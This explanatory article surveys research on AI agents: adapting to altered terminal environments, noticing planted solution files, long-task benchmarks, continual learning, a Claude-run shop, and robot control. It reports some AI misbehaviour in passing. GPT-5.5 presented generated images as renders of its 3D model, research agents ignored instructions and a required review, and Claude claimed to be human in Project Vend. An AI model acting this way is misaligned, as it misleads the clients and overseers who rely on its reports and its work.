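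| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |

The other two sets showed the same pattern. On TB-Lite, the models averaged 63.6% in the original environments and 37.6% in the altered ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, the averages were 56.2% and 39.8%. Success in the original environment did not reliably predict success in the altered one. For example, GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but 12 points worse on the altered ones.

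The gap alone can mislead, because a model with a low success rate can't show a large gap even if it loses most of its successes. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell 14.3 points from 21.1%, losing about two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 fell 9.1 points from 88.8%, losing about a tenth.

The numbers also don't measure how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail, because AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution, which made a drop likely. A GPT-5.5 judge rated 72% of the changes at least four out of five for how plausible they were in practice, but no human panel confirmed those ratings.

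GPT-5.5's score is hard to interpret because the model was used to build the test. The changes target assumptions from its runs, which could make them harder for it than for other models. However, the pipeline discarded every altered task that GPT-5.5 couldn't solve in eight attempts, which favours it. The changes were at least relevant to the other models, which used the affected file or tool in more than 90% of their runs on altered tasks.

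When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the lost performance therefore came from having to discover the change and abandon a plan already under way. The remaining gap shows that some changes were hard to work around even when the models knew about them.

### From noticing a change to acting on it

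To find out where the agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on altered Endless Terminals tasks. An agent counts as observing a change when evidence of it appears on the screen, even if the agent ignores the evidence. It recognizes the change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, and diagnoses it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response. It counts as revising its strategy only when a new approach gets past the obstacle.

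When /workspace becomes read-only, the agent observes the change when "permission denied" appears on the screen. It recognizes the change if it says that saving should have worked, and diagnoses the change if it finds that the folder no longer accepts files. It revises its strategy if it then restores write access and saves the report.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often but differed greatly in what they did next.

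| Share of runs reaching each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Diagnosis also seems to matter when a model revises its strategy. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it revised after a diagnosis, but only 20% of the time when it revised without one. This is a correlation, and some changes may be easier both to diagnose and to fix.

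Some changes produce no error message, so an agent can only catch them by checking whether its results make sense. In one task, the agent has to count the log-file lines that contain words such as ERROR. The altered environment stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts an extra zero byte after each letter, so an ordinary search runs normally and finds nothing. In one run each, GPT-5.4-mini and the generally stronger GPT-5.5 both treated the zero counts as suspicious. GPT-5.4-mini then inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files correctly, while GPT-5.5 repeated the search and reported that the words did not appear.

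GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 with reasoning turned off, so the contrast between them is partly one of settings. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on the altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%, and narrowed both models' gaps. Kimi-2.6, however, did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

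Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also ran with reasoning turned off, almost matched GPT-5.5 on the altered tasks. Kimi-2.6 without reasoning scored 65.5%, more than GPT-5.4-mini at high effort. Something else in the models' training evidently affects whether they adapt.

### Seeing information without using it

Agents can also overlook a change that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. They recorded whether the agent saw the solution and whether it then opened, ran or requested it. On Terminal-Bench, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, it was a command documented as returning the full solution.

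Singh and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B, which found the file in 81.2% of its Terminal-Bench runs but used it in only 37.1%, even though it was prompted to investigate the files it found. In AppWorld, it found the documentation in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%. The other two models in the main comparison, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, showed the same pattern.

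Engländer and colleagues used a language model to check whether the agents had suspected a trap. It read what GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7 wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use, and found no case in which they rejected the solution as suspicious. When GPT-OSS-120B saw a solution in AppWorld and didn't use it, it did not mention the solution at all 78.3% of the time, and another 21.0% of the time it mentioned the command and moved on. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers interrupted GPT-OSS-120B just after it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Its use of the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%.

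This result can be consistent with the 80% recognition rates of GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 because the two situations differ. A read-only folder blocks the agent's plan and produces an error, whereas an agent can ignore an unexpected solution file and continue with its original plan. The models also differ, and GPT-5.5 might have used the file more often. A developer might also prefer an agent that leaves an answer key alone. The solution-file experiment is therefore better evidence that agents overlook what they aren't looking for than that they can't adapt when they have to.

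More reasoning helped here as well. When GPT-OSS-120B saw the file in Terminal-Bench runs, it used it 17.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 45.7% at high effort. A dedicated file-editing tool had the opposite effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the tool raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 46.9% to 50.9% but reduced its use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a familiar tool follows a learned routine instead of examining its surroundings first.

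### Tools and rules that change midway

In the AGNI tasks, the change is already in place when the agent starts. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested changes that come during a session, when relying on recent successes would lead the agent to the wrong choice. The agent handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked reliably at any time, and the reliable group changed without notice several times over 90 turns.

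After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the turns, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 60% for MiMo-V2.5 and 39% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In about half of the turns, GPT-5.5 called all three groups, so one call was bound to go to the right one. It did not find the reliable group and stay with it. Calling every group works well when extra calls are harmless, as they were in this simulation, but would be a poor strategy if every call charged a customer's card.

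Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The study measures consistency as the probability that, if one call were picked at random from each period after a change, all of them would have gone to the reliable group. This probability rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two models barely improved. The samples were small, with 16 runs per model under the ordinary prompt and eight with the added instruction. Still, the results suggest that GPT-5.5 could follow a changing environment efficiently but did not do so by default.

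A change is harder to detect when the agent is still learning the original rule. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a series of decisions in a field such as finance or healthcare, each with a choice of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which action is best, and the agent can try invented cases to learn it. Partway through, a different factor replaces one of those in the rule, and the effect of a third factor reverses. The agent can notice these changes from its worsening results or by testing old cases again.

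Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Sol 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9%, on a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%. Keeping the rule constant raised scores by 6.2 points on average. Letting the agents keep a record of the cases they had already decided raised them by 9.4 points, so gathering evidence was at least as much of a problem as the rule change.

The averages combine very different results for individual models. Keeping the rule constant raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14.7 points but hardly affected GPT-6 Sol's. Wang and colleagues explain that GPT-6 Sol was already close to the score it could reach without a change. Its main difficulty was evidently learning the original rule. The weakest models also gained less than one point, but because they had learned so little about the original rule that changing it could hardly lower their scores.

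Singh and colleagues compare models only with one another, so these results don't show that people would do better. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a simpler test that psychologists have long used, players match cards by an undisclosed feature, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without notice after a number of correct matches. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every language model tested except DeepSeek significantly outperformed people.

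Memory may account for part of that lead if the models could reread their earlier attempts and the people couldn't. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), 11 people averaged 0.782 on a version of the card test without a history of their attempts and 0.838 with one. The card test also has only a few possible rules, and a wrong match immediately shows that something has changed. In a terminal, a failed command may have dozens of causes, and a wrong result may produce no warning. A fair comparison would test experienced system administrators on the same altered tasks.

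### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training can teach a model to adapt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. The model's success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones, so the adaptation gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points.

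They then replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, keeping the total at 8,000. Success on altered test tasks rose to 27.6%, while success on the original ones stayed about the same, at 56.2%. When each training task appeared in both original and altered form, the scores were slightly higher, at 29.5% on altered tasks and 59.8% on original ones. Training on both forms of a task may help a model learn which differences call for a new approach.

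ECHO, a different training method that also trains the model to predict the terminal's output, achieved almost as much without any altered environments. It raised success to 26.3% on altered tasks and 68.7% on original ones. Learning what a command normally does may help the model notice when the result is wrong, although Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation. The gap between original and altered tasks was still 42.4 points, because ECHO improved performance in the original environment even more.

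The model improved further when it had to label the purpose of each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying before running it. Training with this requirement on the paired tasks raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%. Rewarding particular purposes directly was less useful. Under one scheme that gave credit for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, the model followed 88.2% of failures with a step labelled as diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%. However, the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

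Engländer and colleagues had less success with supervised training. None of their three approaches, which included removing files partway through a task and adding them back to imitate a changing environment, made agents use the planted solutions more often. Narrow training seemed to make the problem worse. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of them on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for one trained on a broader range of terminal tasks, but it used the planted solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%. The two studies measured different behaviours, so they don't show that reinforcement learning is the better way to teach adaptation.

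The gains from training in altered environments may also be partly specific to AGNI, which made the changes for both training and testing. A model could learn the kinds of obstacles AGNI tends to create, such as a missing permission or a replaced command. On TB-Lite, which takes its tasks from a separate source but still uses AGNI to change them, the 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 2.7% to 5.0%. A 14-billion-parameter version improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on the altered Endless Terminals tasks and from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite.

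Each altered task contains one main change, and agents get at most 32 turns to finish it, so the tests don't cover several faults at once or a problem that appears days into an assignment. The training experiments also don't show how much a stronger model would benefit from the training. The best of the 8-billion-parameter models solved only 38.8% of the altered Endless Terminals tasks, about half the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

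## Long assignments and learning on the job

An agent working on an assignment that lasts several days has to use what it learns early on in its later work, and ideally in its next assignment too. The altered terminal tasks in AGNI are too short to test this.

Suppose an agent draws charts for a client who can't tell red from green. She sends back a chart and explains the problem, and the agent redraws it in blue and orange. A human designer would also apply the lesson to the client's later maps and slides. Whether the agent does so depends on where it stores the lesson.

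### Where the lesson can go

Developers normally fix a model's weights (its parameters) before release, and using the model doesn't change them. The client's complaint therefore enters only the context window, which holds a limited amount of text. The model can take the complaint into account as long as it is in the window. If the client starts a new conversation and nothing carries over, the model may choose red and green again.

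A larger context window delays the loss within one assignment, but once drafts, messages and tool outputs fill it, the harness has to delete or summarize old text. A summary such as "revised chart 3 at the client's request" records the change but not the reason for it. A more specific summary, such as "chart 3 uses blue and orange", still doesn't help the model choose colors for a map. A later summary based only on one of these can't restore the lost details.

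In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that each round of summarizing could lose the reason a fix failed or details of how a component worked. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra can therefore keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes omit. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental setting and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks.

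Notes in a file can also be useful after the assignment ends, but only if the agent writes the lesson down in a general enough form, opens the file before it starts the next job, and sees that a note about charts applies to a map. If the client's successor has other preferences, the agent has to change the note. An agent may also fail to act on a note it has seen. Engländer and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B often saw a file containing the solution to its task and didn't use it.

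An agent can also turn the lesson into code, such as a program that sets the colours of every chart it draws for this client. It doesn't need to remember the colours as long as it uses the program. However, a map it makes in another application will still have the default colours.

If the lesson changed the model's weights, the agent wouldn't have to look anything up, and it might apply the lesson to maps without a reminder. But it might also start giving all its other clients blue and orange charts, because many users usually share one set of weights.

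### Learning in the weights

Training a model on something new can damage skills it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights in a neural network contribute to many skills.

A model with only two weights can show the effect. Suppose its output for an input (a, b) is w₁a + w₂b. An old task requires the output 1 for the input (1, 0), which the weights (1, 0) produce. A new task requires the output 0 for the input (1, 1), but these weights produce 1. The error depends equally on both weights, so training on the new task lowers both by the same amount until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets the new task right, but its output on the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks, but training didn't reach them because the new examples contained no information about the old task.

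Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, which in this case would lead to (1, −1). For a model that learned from trillions of tokens, choosing and repeating enough old material is expensive, and a company that adapts someone else's model may not have that material. Developers can also penalize changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, although this makes new skills harder to learn. Or they can freeze the original weights and train a small add-on for each client. The add-on for the colour-blind client doesn't affect other clients' charts, but the system has to select the right add-on for each job, and the original model doesn't improve.

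Test-time training adjusts a model's weights while the system is in use. The system could briefly train a copy of the model on several charts that the client has approved, then use the copy to draw the next one. If it then discards the copy, the original model keeps its old skills but learns nothing from the charts. The method is therefore better suited to solving a single puzzle from a few worked examples than to learning a preference that has to last for months.

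A self-adapting model writes its own training material. It might turn the client's complaint into twenty practice questions, with answers, about colours in charts, maps and slides, and then train on them. Reinforcement learning can improve how it writes this material. The system writes several versions, trains a copy of the model on each, and rewards the version whose copy does best on a test. This requires a test for each lesson and a training run for each attempt. A long series of updates can still make the model forget what it learned earlier.

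Google researchers have tried to blur the division between fixed weights and temporary context. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of nested learning processes, each of which compresses its own stream of information. In these terms, an ordinary language model already learns at two speeds. Training slowly compresses a huge amount of text into the weights, and the finished model adapts immediately but temporarily to the text in its context window.

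Behrouz and colleagues propose adding more levels. Their module, HOPE, combines a sequence model that modifies itself with a "continuum memory system", whose parts update at different rates. In principle, the client's complaint could change a fast part immediately and a slower part only if she repeated it, while the slowest parts preserved the general ability to draw charts. The researchers report promising results in language modelling, taking in new knowledge, learning from a few examples, continual learning and reasoning over long contexts. These results support the design but are weak evidence that an agent could learn from one client for months without losing other skills.

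A system that rewrites itself as it runs can also become unstable if each change amplifies the one before. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the same approach to networks that process images, limits the size of each update and proves that the updates can't amplify differences in this way. The network makes these updates as it scans a single image. A system that learns on the job would also need to stay stable over months of work, which is much harder.

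### How METR measures long tasks

An agent can complete a long task without learning anything lasting if it keeps track of what it has done. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before agents tend to fail. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

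METR first hires professionals to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times. There are over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success from the logarithm of the task's length. One can write this curve as

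P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success declines on longer tasks.

If h is eight hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. By the same formula, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one to an employer who can't easily check the work, though the agent would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

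GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

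When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is probably because a strong model succeeds on most of the long tasks available, so the point where the curve falls to 50% lies near or beyond the edge of the data. For example, if a model succeeds on two-thirds of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is 16 hours if the curve's steepness, k, is 1, but about 25 hours if k is 0.6. METR would need enough tasks of that length to determine which estimate is right.

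According to the original paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have grown faster since 2024. Many forecasts of AGI extrapolate this trend. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, most of the new values were within the earlier margins of error, so the trend is fairly robust for this kind of task. However, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole.

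METR also compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, because the people it hires don't know the project. Someone who has worked on the project for a year might need far less time. A long horizon therefore means that an agent can do a substantial job as a newcomer, but it doesn't show that the agent would be faster on a second job for the same client.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

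*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 office, technical and creative tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, matching receipts in an email account with bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent can ask a simulated user. Grading compares the computer's final state with a list of checkpoints, averaging 27 per task. Under the strict measure, an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it gets partial credit for those it passes.

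At launch in June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The agents generally handled individual clicks and commands well. They failed because they dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Recovering from and repairing errors took up less than 7% of their activity.

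Scores have since risen a good deal. The table shows selected results from Steel.dev's leaderboard as of late November 2026. Benchmark versions and settings vary between rows, so small differences in score mean little.

| System | Partial score | Strict completion | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on the tasks that run offline |
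| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's creators |

Astra was also faster in OpenAI's simulations, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The partial scores can still give too favourable an impression. A completed task earns full credit, so Fable 5.1 must have earned about 62% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't complete. Partly finished work is useful if a person can quickly find what is missing, but an expense claim with the wrong amount may cause more trouble than one that nobody has started.

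Freelance projects are longer and more varied. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark based on real commissions, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers supplied projects from 23 fields, and the developers kept 240 projects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

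The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5 from an earlier version of the results. Some of the gain may come from the newer agents' better harness, which included more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The best agent in these results still failed on more than four out of five projects.

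This benchmark still needs human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but the automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human judges gave. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. The pictures looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made them with an image generator instead of rendering them from its 3D model, which was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right application and inspect it, and agents still do that kind of computer work badly.

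On the Remote Labor Index, agents did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon would be meaningless there. Current agents may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet they can finish some programming jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, completion fell to zero on the longest tasks. Many of those tasks are long because they contain many connected steps, each of which depends on information from earlier ones. In the freelance projects, the type of skill probably matters more than the number of steps. Human working time is therefore a good guide to difficulty only when the tasks are otherwise similar.

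### A week of research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on questions with no answer key. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use and additional credit for graphics processors. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

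The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well, as the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and people had to fix only one fault, in the harness. The reviewers also considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents then gave up their best ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals inside the table model, found none that helped, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

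The agents also drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this drift to information lost as the harness condensed the context. A fault in the harness also restarted one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some context. But the two papers were equally poor, so the restarts were probably not the main problem.

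A second test on the table question used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness built for it. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had mainly used artificial ones. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and made no original contribution. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company restricts its use for advanced AI research, and GPT-6 Astra wasn't out yet. Still, the reviewers objected to basic choices of data and logic, so the rejections are unlikely to be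 a matter of taste.

Of these failures, only the drift from instructions was clearly a failure of memory. The agents had the critical reviews and still didn't change direction, so a larger context window would probably not have saved the papers.

### Running a shop for months

In the first phase of an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). Willison writes in a blog post about the experiment, also titled *Project Vend*, that the model had a tool for keeping notes. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into selling goods at a loss, particularly tungsten cubes, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

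In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 took over the shop, with a customer database, a web browser, a reminder tool and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

Anthropic considers the new procedures one of the most effective changes. The model now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and it began to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. The company compares such procedures to an "institutional memory" that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less helpful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.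 Anthropic notes that this agent used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

Much of the learning from the shop's first phase took place outside the model. Anthropic's staff worked out what had gone wrong and changed the tools and instructions, and other staff trained the newer models, though not specifically to run a shop. Anthropic made these changes together and kept adjusting the setup, so the effect of each one is unclear. The company also notes that customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

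The model still made mistakes in new situations. It offered to hire an employee as a security guard for less than the legal minimum wage. It was also ready to agree to a fixed price for onions months ahead, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A procedure could prevent a repeat of either mistake, but someone first has to recognize the mistake and write the procedure.

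### Whether notes are enough

People who see lasting learning as the missing part of AGI can argue that an agent without it will always be like a new employee. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero points for its ability to store new memories. Good notes help such an agent, but an experienced employee also knows many things that are hard to write down.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the writers' own organization, Epoch AI. They gave Claude Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it to design a chart. Its chart was cluttered, while a staff designer's was clean and simple. Across several kinds of work, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. None of their work was good enough to accept without revision, but Epoch had removed a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually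 do it.

Kirgis and colleagues cite another Epoch experiment, by Ou and Burnham, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game. The models could write down what they had learned, but they did not improve after 30 trials. This is evidence against relying on notes, but it doesn't show that changing the weights would have worked better. If a model can't identify why it lost, it has no useful lesson to store in its notes or its weights.

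The opposing view is that long contexts and good notes can provide most of what a model needs to learn on the job. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, and a record of past cases helped the agents in AdaExploreBench. Neither improvement required changing the weights. A person can also read notes, correct them and delete them when a client leaves. A model whose weights keep changing may no longer behave as it did when its developer tested it.

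The higher scores on OSWorld 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index also came without lasting learning, because each task is a separate job and an agent gains nothing from having done the previous one. The scores are good evidence that agents can get much better at long tasks without lasting learning, but because the tasks are separate, they can't show that such learning is unnecessary. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

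Notes are probably enough for lessons that fit in a sentence, such as the client's trouble with red and green, if the agent reliably consults them. The case for changing the model's weights is stronger for skills that take practice, such as judging whether a chart is too crowded or a research idea is worth another day of work. Developers already train such skills into new models, but that doesn't let an agent learn them on the job.

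An experiment could compare the two approaches. Testers could give an agent twenty jobs from the same client, whose preferences it could learn only from her reactions. One version of the agent would start each job from scratch, another would keep its notes, and a third would also update its weights. A human freelancer would do the same jobs. The testers would measure how much each improved between the first job and the last, then retest the third version on its old skills to see what it had forgotten.

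## From decisions to robot movement

Remembering that a mug chips easily helps a household robot only if it can turn the memory into a gentler grip. The robot's motors need numerical targets many times a second, and developers have three main ways to produce them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can output the movements, a reasoning model can direct a VLA, or a reasoning model can set the gripper's position without a VLA.

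### One grasp in three designs

Suppose the robot has to pick up a mug from the worktop. Each design runs a control loop, in which the robot senses its surroundings, receives a command, moves and senses again. At the lowest level, a simple controller for each joint compares the joint's angle q with a target angle q* and applies a torque of

τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d·v,

where v is the joint's speed. The first term pulls the joint toward its target, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. The constants K_p and K_d set the strength of the two effects. This controller contains no AI and typically runs hundreds of times a second. The designs differ in where its targets come from.

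In the first design, the targets come from a VLA. According to the website Understanding Robots, Google researchers made the first VLA, RT-2, by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. A VLA takes the camera images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "pick up the mug", and outputs a short sequence of targets called an action chunk. A chunk of 50 steps might lower the gripper over the mug, close it and begin the lift. Long chunks need fewer calls to the model, but the robot doesn't look again until it has finished the steps it is executing. If the mug slides away at step 10, the robot still carries out the other 40 steps as if the mug hadn't moved.

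A VLA usually moves smoothly but often fails on tasks that its training didn't cover. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on eight unfamiliar tasks with a real robot. It succeeded 6.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. A modified version, which could look up the matching moment in ten demonstrations of the new task, succeeded 23.8% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives these rates as 2.7% and 25.0%, but either way the modified version failed about three times out of four.

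In the second design, a reasoning model directs the VLA. A forerunner, Google's SayCan from 2022, used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, which other software carried out. Newer systems connect the two levels more closely. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), π0.5 proposed 50 steps at a time. Astra then either let the robot execute the first one to 15 of them or replaced them with a correction of one to five steps. For example, if π0.5 reached for a bowl instead of the mug next to it, Astra could move the gripper above the mug and let π0.5 close the gripper. In 50 attempts at two-armed tasks, 85.6% of the executed steps came from π0.5.

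The third design has no VLA. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) have Astra specify how far the gripper should move in metres, how it should rotate and how wide it should open. If the gripper starts at position p and Astra outputs a movement Δp, the target is p + Δp, and ordinary software moves the joints to reach it. Astra then receives new images and the remaining distance to the target. If the target was six centimetres down and the gripper stopped two centimetres short, the fingers may have hit the rim of the mug, so Astra can raise them and try again. The software rejects movements the joints can't make, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions or grip securely.

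### Force and contact

A small error in position often does no harm while the gripper is moving through the air. Once the gripper touches a mug, the same error changes how hard it presses. Suppose the mug is eight centimetres wide and the robot commands its two fingers to close to a gap of six centimetres. The mug stops each finger one centimetre short of its target, and the finger's controller keeps pushing. If the controller pushes with 10 newtons per centimetre of error, each finger presses on the mug with 10 newtons.

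Whether this is enough depends on friction. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold a mug of weight W if

2μN ≥ W,

where μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A 350-gram mug weighs about 3.4 newtons. With a μ of 0.4, each finger has to press with at least 4.3 newtons, so the grip holds. If the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.15, each finger needs 11.4 newtons, and the mug slips. Pressing much harder would solve that problem but might break a thin glass. A photograph shows the mug's width but says little about its weight or how slippery it is, so the robot often has to find out by touching it.

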